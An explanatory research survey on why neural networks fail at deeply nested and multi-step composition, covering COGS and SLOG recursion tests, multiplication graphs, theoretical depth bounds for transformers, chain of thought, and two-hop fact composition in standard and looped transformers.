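The recursion tests in *COGS* use clauses within clauses ("Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced") and prepositional phrases within prepositional phrases ("the ball in the bottle on the table"). Kim and Linzen trained on depths 0 to 2 and tested on depths 3 to 12. The transformer got almost nothing right, and the best LSTM got about 1% right, all at depth 3. Csordás and colleagues raised the overall COGS score to 81%, but the score on these tests stayed at zero.

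In 90.3% of the errors, the network ended its output too early, as networks had done on SCAN's length split. Output length can't be the whole explanation, though, because the LSTMs got 68% of the ordinary test examples with more than 95 output tokens right, compared with 2% of the examples with deeper prepositional phrases.

The notation may also cause some of the errors. COGS formulas label each person, thing and event with the position of its word, as in x₁₂, so a longer sentence needs labels that never occurred in training. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, consider the recursion tests practically impossible for this reason. Kim and Linzen had found that the labels were the only mistake in just 0.5% of the incorrect outputs. But the notation could still cause more errors than that, because a network that can't write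 the next label may stop early, and the output would then be missing more than labels.

*SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) is a better test of depth. It adds depth 4 to the training data and tests on depth 3 and depths 5 to 12. The depth-3 sentences are new, but they are usually shorter than the depth-4 sentences in training. *SLOG* also adds centre embedding, where one clause interrupts another, as in "the mouse that the cat that the dog chased held". The table gives the accuracy of a transformer trained from scratch, two pretrained language models (T5 and LLaMA) and the AM-Parser, which has grammatical structure built in. The last column gives the accuracy of a newer parser from *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, 2026).

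| Structure and depth | Transformer | T5 | LLaMA | AM-Parser | Wei's parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases, 3 | 98.7% | 93.1% | 98.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Prepositional phrases, 5–12 | 13.1% | 16.6% | 20.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Clauses at the end, 3 | 55.2% | 60.9% | 98.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Clauses at the end, 5–12 | 0.9% | 5.3% | 12.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Centre embedding, 3 | 0% | 64.1% | 50.7% | 100% | 100% |
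| Centre embedding, 5–12 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99.5% | 100% |

Length and depth both cause failures, but length does not easily explain the transformer's complete failure on centre embedding at depth 3. Li and colleagues also sorted the deeper sentences by the length of the correct formula. When it was longer than any formula in training, every transformer got every sentence wrong. When it was not, LLaMA got 46.0% of the prepositional phrases and 40.2% of the end clauses right, but still none of the centre embeddings.

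In the AM-Parser, a neural network predicts each word's grammatical type and a tree that connects the words, and fixed rules then build the formula. The parser can handle nesting deeper than in training, but only in sentences that fit the kind of tree it uses. It got every question like "What did Ava say that the cat saw?" wrong, because the correct tree has crossing branches. It scored 70.8% on SLOG overall, while the transformers scored at most 40.6%.

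Wei's parser learns its rules for combining words. It repeatedly updates each word's state from the states of its neighbours, using the same weights each time. Its perfect scores on recursion are less surprising than they look, because Wei trained it on step-by-step parses that a program had produced, and a fixed procedure converts its output into a formula. The parser therefore didn't have to infer the trees or write a long formula. Transformers that do write the formula have improved less. *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) reports that extra pretraining on changes to sentence structure raised T5's score on centre embedding at depth 5 or more by 8 or 14 points, depending on the version. That experiment used a notation without variable labels.

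Moisio and colleagues have largely fixed another structural failure in COGS. In training, phrases like "a cat on a mat" appear only as objects, and the test uses them as subjects. A small transformer initially got about 2% of these sentences right. Adding 60% more sentences of the same kinds made no difference. Adding new kinds of noun phrase, such as "a big dog" and "a mouse that walked", raised accuracy step by step to about 70%, and two artificial kinds brought it to 92.4%. None of the added sentences used a phrase like "a cat on a mat" as a subject. The failure, which earlier researchers had blamed on the transformer, came mostly from a lack of variety in the training data. But in this test a familiar phrase appears in a new position and the nesting gets no deeper, so more varied data may not fix failures on recursion.

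### Multiplication as a graph

By 2023, language models could do many tasks that had defeated these small networks, and it was unclear whether they were combining steps or had seen similar problems before. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, studied this with logic puzzles, a number-selection problem and long multiplication. They represented each solution as a computation graph, which resembles an expression tree except that several later steps can use the same result. For 7×49, the steps are:

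- 7×9 = 63, so write 3 and carry 6
- 7×4 = 28
- 28+6 = 34
- join 34 and 3 to get 343

The longest path goes through a multiplication, a carry, a sum and the final joining, so the depth is 4 on this count. Products of larger numbers have deeper graphs and also wider ones, and the extra width means the solver has to keep track of more values at once.

Without fine-tuning on multiplication, GPT-4 got 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right, and ChatGPT got 55%. Accuracy fell to nearly zero as the numbers grew. The experimenters then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million products, up to three digits by three or four digits by two. It became almost perfect on new products of these sizes, but its accuracy dropped sharply when the computation graph was deeper or wider than those in training.

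When GPT-3 was trained on fully worked solutions, it was again almost perfect on graphs of the sizes it had seen in training and failed entirely on deeper or wider ones. Continuing to train long after accuracy had levelled off didn't help either, and cost $50,000 with answers alone and $40,000 with worked solutions.

Dziri and colleagues conclude that the models match fragments of graphs. On this account, a model recognises part of a computation that it saw in training and reproduces the result, without having learned a rule that would also cover unfamiliar parts. They counted how often the partial computations in a test problem had occurred in training, and attribute some of the models' success to this exposure. They also looked for shortcuts with a measure called relative information gain:

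(H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about an output digit Y, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains given the input digits X. A value of 1 means that X determines Y completely. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, so a number ending in 7 times a number ending in 9 always ends in 3. The models learned such patterns and often got the first or last digits right in answers that were otherwise wrong. A partly correct answer therefore doesn't prove that a model carried out part of the procedure.

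The evidence for fragment matching is suggestive but not conclusive, because a model that learns general rules would also do better on fragments it had practised often. The failure on larger graphs is stronger evidence, but larger products also need longer worked solutions, and SLOG shows that transformers can fail on length as well as depth. Dziri and colleagues also argue that writing one token at a time is a fundamental obstacle that step-by-step solutions can't remove, but fine-tuning one model of that period can't establish such a general claim.

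### How errors compound

The simplest explanation for failures on deep problems is that small errors accumulate. Suppose that a solution takes n steps, that a model gets each step right with probability p regardless of the others, and that a single error ruins the answer. The probability of a correct answer is then

pⁿ

If the model gets each step right with probability p = 0.95, it solves 90% of two-step problems, 66% of eight-step problems and 19% of 32-step problems. To solve 90% of the 32-step problems, it would need to get 99.7% of individual steps right.

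This formula counts operations but ignores how they are arranged. Adding 32 numbers takes 31 operations, so the formula gives the same result for a balanced tree of depth 5 and a chain of depth 31. It therefore can't explain why the GRU did worse on right-heavy arithmetic than on left-heavy arithmetic of the same size, or why tree shape matters in Countdown.

Real errors are also not independent. If a model misreads an operation in 5% of problems, and gets it wrong every time it occurs in those problems, it will still solve the other 95%, however often the operation occurs. Some other errors don't change the final answer. In the ListOps example above, a model that mistakenly picks 7 as the smaller of 4 and 7 still arrives at 9.

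A model that checks its work can do much better than the formula predicts. If it corrects four out of five errors before using the result, its effective p rises from 0.95 to 0.99, and its success rate on 32-step problems rises from 19% to 72%.

Other omissions make the formula overestimate accuracy. The probability p may fall as intermediate results grow longer than any in training, as happened with the strings in PCFG SET. A model may also fail to attempt the composition, which could be why Yuan and colleagues' model did much worse on pairs of functions than expected from its single-step errors.

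SLOG found much lower accuracy at greater depths than the formula predicts. The transformer trained from scratch got 98.7% of prepositional phrases right at depth 3. If each level had the same independent chance of error, it would still get about 95% right at depth 12, because 0.987⁴ ≈ 0.95. Its accuracy over depths 5 to 12 was 13.1%. The remaining errors of Wei's parser also don't look random. The parser got 41.4% of one set of 1,000 questions right. Wei sorted these questions into ten grammatical patterns and found that the parser got every question right in six patterns and every question wrong in the other four.

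*Nested Depth Generalization in Transformers* tested general-purpose language models on logical expressions of increasing depth. The models had trouble with highly nested expressions despite fine-tuning, long chains of thought and attempts to check their own work. Small errors compounded through the nested steps and reached the final answer.

### The dispute over long puzzles

A 2025 dispute about reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, was also about whether failures come from accumulated slips or from a deeper inability. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues, compared such models with ordinary counterparts, for example DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, on puzzles that could be made larger by adding disks, checkers, blocks or people who had to cross a river. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models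 and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the largest, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning only delays the collapse and that both kinds of model have the same fundamental limitation.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose acknowledgements credit the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, rejects this conclusion for three reasons. The models had limited room for their answers, and some of their outputs acknowledged this. Some of the puzzles had no solution, so a score of zero on them was meaningless. The length of a solution is also a poor measure of how hard it is to find.

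In the Tower of Hanoi, a short rule gives every move, but transferring n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. A model that knew the rule perfectly but made an error on one move in a thousand, on average, would complete the ten-disk puzzle 36% of the time and the fifteen-disk puzzle practically never. Accuracy can therefore fall to zero even when a model fully knows the method. The reply recommends accepting other forms of solution. Asking for a short program that prints the moves would test whether the model knows the method without requiring thousands of flawless steps.

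These results show that the models of early 2025 could not reliably write out very long solutions, but the critics are right that they don't establish a fundamental limit on reasoning. The results are less informative about nesting, because adding a disk makes both the solution longer and the recursion deeper. DeepSeek-R1 dates from January 2025, and the puzzle size at which it failed doesn't indicate where a reasoning model of late 2026 would fail, if it failed at all.

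Other experiments vary nesting more directly. *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (Zhiyuan He, 2026) used Boolean algebra, arithmetic and propositional logic with a controllable depth. Standard transformers struggled with deeper nesting than in training even when they did well on longer sequences without nesting, so a lack of practice with long sequences can't account for the failure. One possible cause is the transformer's fixed number of layers. *Nested Depth Generalization in Transformers* found mild signs of success beyond the training depth, but only in large models trained from scratch on many examples.

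## Can a transformer compute deeply nested functions at all?

A network may fail on a deeply nested problem because no setting of its weights would solve it, or because training didn't find a setting that would. If no such setting exists, more training data can't help, and the network needs more layers, more width or room to write out its steps. If one exists, different data or a different training method might be enough. It is hard to tell which is the case from experiments like those on SLOG and long multiplication, because they test only the weights that training produced. A mathematical proof can cover every possible setting.

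A transformer may be unable to compute some deeply nested functions because it has a fixed number of layers. A 32-layer network passes each token through the same 32 layers whether the prompt asks for 2+3 or for an expression with fifty nested brackets. Each layer processes all positions in the text simultaneously, so a result computed at one position is available to the others only in the next layer. If the model writes no intermediate steps, the number of layers therefore limits how many computations it can do one after another before it answers. A 32-layer network may still be able to compute 33 nested operations by regrouping them so that fewer have to be done in sequence.

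### A bound for one layer

The clearest proof concerns a single layer and two functions. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, consider a prompt that lists everyone's mother ("the mother of John is Helen"), then everyone's profession ("Helen is a doctor"), and then asks for the profession of John's mother. The first list is the function g, the second is f, and each has n entries. The layer has H attention heads, which work side by side. Each head outputs d numbers, and the network stores each number with p bits of precision. The layer can't answer all such questions correctly if

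H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

To prove this, Peng and colleagues divide the prompt between three people, Faye, Grace and Xavier. Faye knows f, Grace knows g, and all three know the question, x. Faye and Grace can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace only needs to tell Xavier that John's mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know that the answer depends on Helen, so she has to send the whole list of professions. If each of n people can have any of n professions, there are nⁿ possible lists, and it takes n log₂ n bits to specify one. If Faye sends fewer bits, at least two lists produce the same message. Xavier can't tell which of them is the real one, so he will sometimes be wrong when John's mother is someone whose profession differs between them.

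An attention layer is in the same position as Xavier. Each head computes a weighted average over the whole text, which has the form

(F + G + X) / (F′ + G′ + X′)

F is the contribution of the tokens that list f, and F′ is the total weight on those tokens. The other letters stand for the tokens of g and of the question. Since F consists of d numbers and F′ is a single number, all the information the H heads carry about f fits into H(d + 1)p bits. The weights depend on the question, which mentions John but not his mother, Helen. The layer can find John's mother, but it averages over the list of professions at the same time, so it can't use her name to select the right profession.

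A layer with 8 heads, 64 numbers per head and 16 bits per number can carry 8 × 65 × 16 = 8,320 bits about f. A list of 512 professions contains 512 × 9 = 4,608 bits, so the theorem doesn't apply. A list of 1,024 contains 10,240 bits, which is 1,920 more than the layer can carry. For random functions, Peng and colleagues prove that the error rate is then at least the shortfall divided by 3n log₂ n, which here is 1,920 / 30,720, or about 6%. This minimum never exceeds one third, however long the lists are, so although the theorem rules out reliable answers, it allows a layer to be right most of the time.

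The limit also applies to tasks other than composition. Peng and colleagues point out that the same proof covers answering "where was Einstein born?" after a list of birthplaces, provided the layer has to answer at the last token instead of at the name. In both cases, one look-up depends on the result of another, and a single layer can't do them in order.

### More layers

Language models have dozens of layers, so a bound for one layer doesn't apply to them directly. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a bound for any fixed number of layers L. It concerns decoder-only transformers, in which each token can use only the tokens before it, as in today's language models. Their task applies L functions in a row. Each function after the first takes the previous result together with one part of a query, and the prompt gives the functions in reverse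 order, with the query at the end. A network with L layers can't do this if

Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where n is now the length of the prompt. With one more layer, it can do the task with a number of weights that grows only very slowly with the prompt.

The bound needs no unproven assumptions, but it applies only to prompts far longer than any real one, so it can't explain any failure on a real prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, Hdp is 32 × 128 × 16 = 65,536. For the bound to apply to even a two-layer network of this width, the prompt would need at least 65,536²⁵⁶ tokens, a number with more than 1,200 digits. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) does the calculation for a full-sized model with 28 layers and gets a number with about 10³⁴ digits.

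Other proofs compare transformers with electronic circuits. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and moderate size and precision can compute only functions in a class called TC⁰, which a circuit can compute with a fixed number of layers of simple gates, including gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on. If a widely accepted conjecture holds, this class doesn't include evaluating nested true-or-false formulas of every size, so every such transformer that answers without writing out steps fails on some sufficiently large formula. The proofs don't establish how large that formula is for a network with 32 layers.

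### Eight steps in three rounds

Following a chain of eight pointers seems to require eight steps in order, but three rounds are enough. Suppose that A points to B, B to C, and so on up to I, and the question is where one arrives eight steps after A. In each round, every letter replaces its own pointer with that of the letter it points to. Leaving out the pointers that the answer doesn't need, this gives

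```
start     A→B  B→C  C→D  D→E  E→F  F→G  G→H  H→I
round 1   A→C       C→E       E→G       G→I
round 2   A→E                 E→I
round 3   A→I
```

The first round composes neighbouring steps in pairs, the second composes pairs of pairs, and the third joins the two halves. Each round doubles the length of the jumps, so 1,024 steps take ten rounds. Attention suits this method well because it can update every letter's pointer at once.

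Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, built a transformer that works this way. Its task is to go back to the last earlier occurrence of the current letter, move to the letter after it, and repeat this k times. In the string baebcabebdea, the first hop from the final a leads to b and the second to c. The construction needs log₂ k layers, rounded down, plus two. They also trained small transformers on strings of 100 letters, and these learned the task with roughly the number of layers the construction needs. Networks with four layers managed up to four hops, those with five managed eight, and those with six managed sixteen. Their attention patterns closely matched the intermediate pointers of the construction.

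Doubling works only if a network can combine two steps before their input is available. Two look-ups can be combined into one of the same size, but the steps in Chen and colleagues' task can't be combined early because each needs part of the query. The query comes at the end of the prompt, so the earlier tokens that list the functions can't use it. In an encoder, a transformer whose tokens can also use later ones, a number of layers proportional to log L is enough for the same task. The bound is therefore compatible with the doubling construction, and the order of the information in a prompt can determine how many layers a problem needs.

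Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, used doubling for two broader problems. The first is tracking the state of a system through n updates, when the system has a fixed number of possible states. This takes 4 log₂ n + 5 layers, with the logarithm rounded up, so 32 layers are enough for 64 updates and 80 layers for 262,144. (Merrill and Sabharwal quote 107 and 440,000 because they don't round the logarithm.) The second is deciding whether a path connects two points in a network of n points. With 32 layers, their construction handles 128 points, but it also needs n³ blank tokens, which is about two million. These figures are for one construction, and a better one might do more with the same number of layers.

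Merrill and Sabharwal then trained transformers to track five objects through a long series of rearrangements. Among networks of equal width with 6 to 24 layers, about 4.8 additional layers doubled the number of rearrangements that the best network could follow. In a six-layer network, doubling the width added only about seven rearrangements. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) similarly compares one layer with two for depth-first search, which follows one path as far as possible before backing up. A single layer needs a size (heads times width times precision) proportional to N² for densely connected graphs of N points, while two layers of about N log N each are enough.

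### What trees require

The shape of an expression tree, as well as its depth, affects what a network needs to evaluate it. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna, 2025) studies a general class of tree-shaped questions. Each node of the tree carries a vector. A leaf's answer is its own vector, and any other node's answer is whichever of its children's answers best matches that node's vector. This rule can express logic. For example, if "false" and "and" are both (0, 1), and "true" and "or" are both (1, 0), then an "and" node picks "false" whenever one of its children is false.

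Yehudai and colleagues proved what three kinds of network need to answer every such question with n nodes. If the conjecture about circuits is right, none of the three can do this with a completely fixed design.

| Network | What has to grow with the tree | Rounds of computation |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer without written steps | Layers, one for each level of the tree | One per level |
| Recurrent network | Memory, between log n and n depending on the order of the input | One per node |
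| Two-layer transformer with chain of thought | Written tokens, n in all | One per node |

The transformer solves all the sub-questions on a level at once, starting from the bottom. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves has ten levels and needs about ten layers. A chain with 1,024 leaves has 1,023 levels and would need about as many layers with this construction. Doubling could reduce that number if neighbouring steps can be combined.

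The memory a recurrent network needs depends on how many unfinished results it has to hold. Yehudai and colleagues define a "memory rank", which is 0 for a leaf. If the operands of a branching point have ranks a and b, with a at least as large as b, its rank is the larger of a and b + 1. The chain ((A+B)+C)+D has rank 1, and so does a chain with 1,024 leaves, because the network only has one result to keep at a time. The balanced tree with 1,024 leaves has rank 10. The chain therefore needs the least memory in a recurrent network, although it needs the most layers in a transformer.

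The network needs this little memory only if it reads the larger operand first. If it reads A−(B−(C−D)) from left to right, it has to hold A, B and C until it reaches D. This fits Hupkes and colleagues' finding that their GRU had more trouble with right-heavy expressions than with left-heavy ones.

### Written steps

A chain of thought can let a model solve deeper problems by writing more text, because each token it writes brings another round of computation. In the example of John's mother, the model first writes "Helen". In the next round, it can look up that name in the list of professions, which a single layer can do. This is like letting Xavier tell Faye the name before she sends her message. With 1,024 professions, she then needs to send 10 bits instead of 10,240.

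Chen and colleagues show that a one-layer transformer that writes out L steps can do the task that an L-layer transformer can't do without written steps. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) shows that, without the content of its chain of thought, no transformer can be more accurate than the best circuit with a fixed number of layers, however it was trained. To exceed this limit, the chain must contain tokens that build on one another, and the number of such steps must grow with the input.

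Written steps add depth less efficiently than layers do. By doubling, a deep transformer can follow 1,024 pointers in about a dozen layers, but Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer needs at least 1,024 written tokens unless it is extremely wide. Merrill and Sabharwal show that if the number of written tokens grows only with log n, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can still compute only functions in TC⁰. The model also writes its results one at a time, even when they don't depend on each other, so a balanced tree's low depth doesn't reduce the number of written steps. Longer chains also give errors more chances to compound.

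The number of tokens needed also depends on the format of the steps. The construction by Yehudai and colleagues uses one token per node, but their network receives the tree's structure along with the input. An earlier construction by Feng and colleagues takes arithmetic expressions with ordinary brackets and rewrites the whole remaining expression after each operation. For an expression of 100 symbols, that comes to roughly 100 + 99 + 98 + …, or about 5,000 tokens instead of 100.

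In *Reasoning about Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) studied the minimum number of tokens a model needs to solve a problem, assuming it can use only a fixed amount of information from earlier text for each new token. Under this assumption, following k pointers takes about k tokens, however long the list of pointers is. Deciding whether a path connects two points takes a number of tokens at least proportional to the number of connections. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the path problem and two others, with up to 101 items. With reasoning switched on, the model was almost perfect, and its token use grew roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. With reasoning off, its accuracy fell towards chance. When they instead asked it to reason in its visible answer, limits of 50 or 100 words closed only part of the gap on the path problem, while 200 words were enough.

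### Failures far below the limits

Many of the failures in experiments occur on problems that these theorems don't cover, so the theorems can't explain them. In one of three problems, Tomlinson and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether a string of zeros and ones contained more ones. A circuit can do this with a single gate, so the problem is well within TC⁰, and it has no nesting. When the model answered without reasoning, it still did no better than chance on longer strings. This can't be due to a lack of layers, though it might be due to a limit on the information available to each token.

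Written steps also help on problems that are shallow compared with the network. Kurtulush tested three models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take two to eight steps. Qwen-2.5-7B got 23% right when it had to answer within 32 tokens and 91% with a chain of thought. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 14% to 74%, and Qwen-2.5-32B from 40% to 94%. Without written steps, accuracy fell as problems needed more steps, while with them it hardly changed. This suggests that the models can't do enough sequential computation without writing steps down. But even the shallowest model has 28 layers, far more than the number of steps in any problem. Either each step uses several layers, or the models haven't learned to use their layers efficiently.

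A network can also fail despite having enough rounds of computation. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly, so an experimenter can give it as many rounds as a problem needs. After training on chains of one to five hops, it had perfect accuracy on chains of up to eight, provided it had at least as many rounds as hops. At ten hops, its accuracy dropped to chance, even with enough rounds. On another task, after training up to depth 8, its accuracy stayed above 90% up to depth 14. On both tasks, the procedure the network had learned limited the depth it could handle.

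Some failures occur at a depth of only two or three. As anecdotal evidence that composition is hard for models with many layers, Peng and colleagues report errors that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard made before late January 2024. In one prompt, Jan's birthday is a year after Nancy's, and Nancy is seven years older than John. Asked for the age difference between Jan and John, GPT-4 answered eight years instead of six. The models were free to reason step by step. The bound did not cause these errors, because the prompt involves only three people. A list with three entries contains about five bits, and a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B can carry more than 66,000.

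*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a more systematic case. The prompt consists of three people's birth years, three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, and a question about a birth year. To answer it directly, a model has to find the right person and then that person's year. Even models with eight billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat guessing, which gives 33%. When the prompt contained no other text, the best model reached about 50%, while every model scored at least 99% on questions that needed one look-up. Sanford and colleagues' construction follows two pointers with three layers, so a shortage of layers is an unlikely cause. These models could do each look-up but had not learned to use the result of the first in the second.

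## Why can a network know both steps and still fail to chain them?

Suppose a model has learned from one sentence that Barack's wife is Michelle, and from another that Michelle was born in 1964. To say when Barack's wife was born, it could write "Michelle" and then recall her birth year. Without that written step, it has to recall both facts in order during a single pass through its layers. The question doesn't mention Michelle, the bridge that the first step produces and the second step needs. The models in *Physics of Language Models* failed on similar questions even with both facts in the prompt. When the facts are in the network's weights instead, success depends largely on which layers hold them.

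### Evidence from pretrained models

Ofir Press and colleagues coined the term "compositionality gap" for the share of two-step questions that a model gets wrong even though it knows both facts. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) reported in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* that the gap was considerable in a range of language models and did not shrink as models grew. Khandelwal and Pavlick still found such a gap in 2025.

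Research from 2024 suggests that the second step is the weak one. According to Wang and colleagues, Sohee Yang and colleagues found substantial evidence that language models carry out the first step internally, but not that they carry out the second. *Hopping Too Late*, by Eden Biran and colleagues, reports a similar result. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites it as part of the evidence that models often retrieve the bridge correctly but then don't use it in their higher layers. Balesni, Korbak and Evans studied facts that a model learns separately, and called the failure to combine them the "two-hop curse".

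The cause is hard to find using real facts, because a web page in the training data may state the birth year of Barack Obama's wife directly, which would let a network answer without chaining the two steps. Experimenters therefore train small networks only on invented facts.

### Late success and permanent failure

Wang and colleagues generated 2,000 entities with 20 facts about each, and trained an eight-layer transformer on all 40,000 facts. They also trained it on two-step questions built from only 95% of the facts, with 7.2 questions per fact. The other 5% never appeared in a two-step question during training.

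The network had fitted its training data after about 14,000 training steps. Until then, it had never got more than 9.2% of new two-step questions right, even when they used facts from the 95%. The experimenters kept training it, and accuracy on questions that used those facts approached 100% after about fifty times as many training steps. Generalisation that arrives long after a network has fitted its training data is called grokking. On questions that combined two facts from the 5%, accuracy was still zero after two million training steps.

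Using each fact in more questions helped, while adding more entities and facts in the same proportions made no difference. With 18 questions per fact instead of 7.2, the network got 96.7% of the new questions right before it had finished fitting the training data, though it still failed on facts it had only seen alone.

The amount the network has to store may explain why success came so late. A network that memorises everything must store 40,000 facts and 7.2 × 38,000 = 273,600 two-step answers. A network that chains facts needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. Memorising is quicker to learn, but training also includes weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights and eventually favours the solution that stores less. Consistent with this explanation, success came earlier when weight decay was stronger.

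### Facts in the wrong layers

The second copy is necessary because each layer has its own weights. Wang and colleagues traced the computation by replacing parts of the network's internal state with those from another question and checking whether the answer changed. In the example, the first five layers would turn "Barack" and "wife" into Michelle, and the last three would combine Michelle with "born in". The lower layers may have stored Michelle's birth year, but they have already run by the time the network has found Michelle. The upper layers need their own copy of the fact, and they acquire one only if training has used that fact as a second step. For the facts in the 5%, the network found the bridge correctly but had no copy of the next fact in its upper layers.

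The network struggles because it must do the steps in order, not because it needs two facts. Deciding which of two people is younger also takes two facts, but a network can look up both birth years at once in its lower layers and compare them higher up. On comparisons like this, the same type of transformer did generalise to facts it had only seen alone, again after prolonged training.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the two-step experiment and varied the two facts separately. The table shows their results for new questions. The looped network in the last column uses the same four layers twice.

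| First fact | Second fact | Standard network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in combinations | Used in combinations | 100% | 100% |
| Only seen alone | Used in combinations | Partial success, late in training | 97% |
| Used in combinations | Only seen alone | Near chance | 97% |
| Only seen alone | Only seen alone | Near chance | 84% |

The first step only requires the network to represent Michelle the same way whichever fact leads to her. To test this, the experimenters replaced the internal state that represented the bridge with the state produced by a different fact about the same entity. For example, they could replace the state from "Barack's wife" with the state from "Sasha's mother", since both lead to Michelle. Early in training, the network usually answered wrongly after the swap. It began to answer correctly at about the time its accuracy on new questions rose, first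 for facts used in combinations and later for the others.

The second step fails because, on questions about a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers learn only to pass it on to the output. Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by training the upper layers further on the facts that the network had only seen alone, presented as internal states instead of words. They added no two-step questions. Accuracy improved substantially on both kinds of question that had failed. This is stronger evidence than the tracing because the experiment changed the supposed cause and reduced the failure.

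### Using the same layers again

A looped, or recurrent-depth, transformer passes its internal state through the same layers several times. A fact stored once is then available in every pass, so the network can find Michelle in the first pass and her birth year in the second. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026), a four-layer network that used its layers once never learned to combine facts that had only appeared alone in training. With two passes, it learned to do so after about 7,000 rounds of training on the data, and with four passes, after about 2,000. Zhang and colleagues also tested looped networks on real facts from the Wikidata database, written in ordinary sentences. These networks answered 74% to 79% of questions correctly when the second fact had only appeared alone in training, and 62% to 66% when both facts had.

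Even a looped network cannot immediately use a new fact at every step, however. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught 2,000 new facts to networks with shared layers that had already learned to chain facts. The networks could immediately use a new fact as the first step. When the new fact was the second step, they found the bridge but not the answer. Asked for the birth year of a man's wife, such a network would be able to use a newly learned marriage immediately, but not a newly learned birth year. Using new facts in the second step required either another long period of training or many more examples that combined them.

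The same experiments showed that grokking is avoidable. When He and colleagues added training questions that used each neglected fact in both positions, the network needed about 300,000 training steps instead of more than a million, and it still found the bridge on the way to its answers. When they added questions with the neglected facts in second position only, accuracy also rose late in training, as in grokking, but the network no longer found the bridge. A sudden late improvement therefore doesn't prove that a network has learned to chain.

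In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) set a harder test with two separate worlds of 500 entities each. The network learned all the facts of both worlds but saw two-step questions about only the first. A plain looped network correctly answered 71.1% of new questions about the first world and 8.3% of those about the second. The experimenters could read the correct bridge from the internal state with almost complete certainty, so the first pass did not cause the failures.

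The bridge was in the wrong form for the second pass. The network represents each word it reads as a vector, and it had learned to look up facts about Michelle from the vector for "Michelle". The first pass produced a vector that pointed in a rather different direction. The similarity between the two (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) averaged 0.27 for the second world. When Fu and colleagues replaced about half of the first-pass vector with the word's own vector, accuracy in both worlds rose to nearly 100% without further training.

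They then built this correction into a new design, DiscoLoop, which converts its current prediction back into word vectors after each pass and adds them to its internal state. This resembles a chain of thought that the network never writes out. DiscoLoop was almost perfect in both worlds, and in the second it still got about 95% right when the facts were in English sentences. The benefit was much smaller in ordinary language modelling, where the average score on seven standard benchmarks rose from 49.3 to 50.5 for models with 440 million weights.

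Extra passes can also let a network follow longer chains than it saw in training. Kohli and colleagues trained networks on chains of up to 12 facts and then allowed more passes at test time. A network trained with six passes could then follow chains of 14 facts, and one trained with eight could follow 19. Every fact had appeared in combinations during training, so the experiment tests depth separately from the problem of neglected facts. But as passes were added, the right answer's lead over its nearest rival grew to a peak and then shrank, an effect known as overthinking. The peak was lower for longer chains, so a smaller decline could produce a wrong answer.

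In a related experiment, the training chains grew by one fact each time the network mastered the current length. The network needed more than 1.3 million training steps to master chains of four facts, but only a few thousand more for each additional fact, up to 19. Most of the training apparently went into learning a rule the network could repeat.

### Learning to predict every word

These remedies worked in networks trained only on the final answer to each question, whereas a language model is normally trained on every word of a text. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, point out that this gives the network a competing task. After "Barack's wife's", the next word might be "birthplace", "mother" or "job", so training pushes the network to predict which of these comes next at the point where it should be working out that the wife is Michelle.

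Zhang and Chen used the two worlds of Fu and colleagues but wrote the facts as short sentences. A standard transformer, a plain looped one and DiscoLoop each answered at most 1.2% of the questions about the second world correctly, even when they trained on the answers alone. There were only two two-step sentences for each fact in the first world, and Zhang and Chen think a plain looped network needs many more. They think DiscoLoop fails for a different reason: its second pass can copy an answer that the first pass has already produced, so training does less to teach it the second look-up.

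They therefore designed a family of looped networks called Baton, which stores the bridge as a word vector in a separate slot for the second pass to read. When trained on answers alone, two of the three versions reached 98% to 100% on the second world and stayed there. When trained on every word, one of these two never got above 1%. The other peaked between 50% and 98%, depending on the run, and finished between 14% and 86%.

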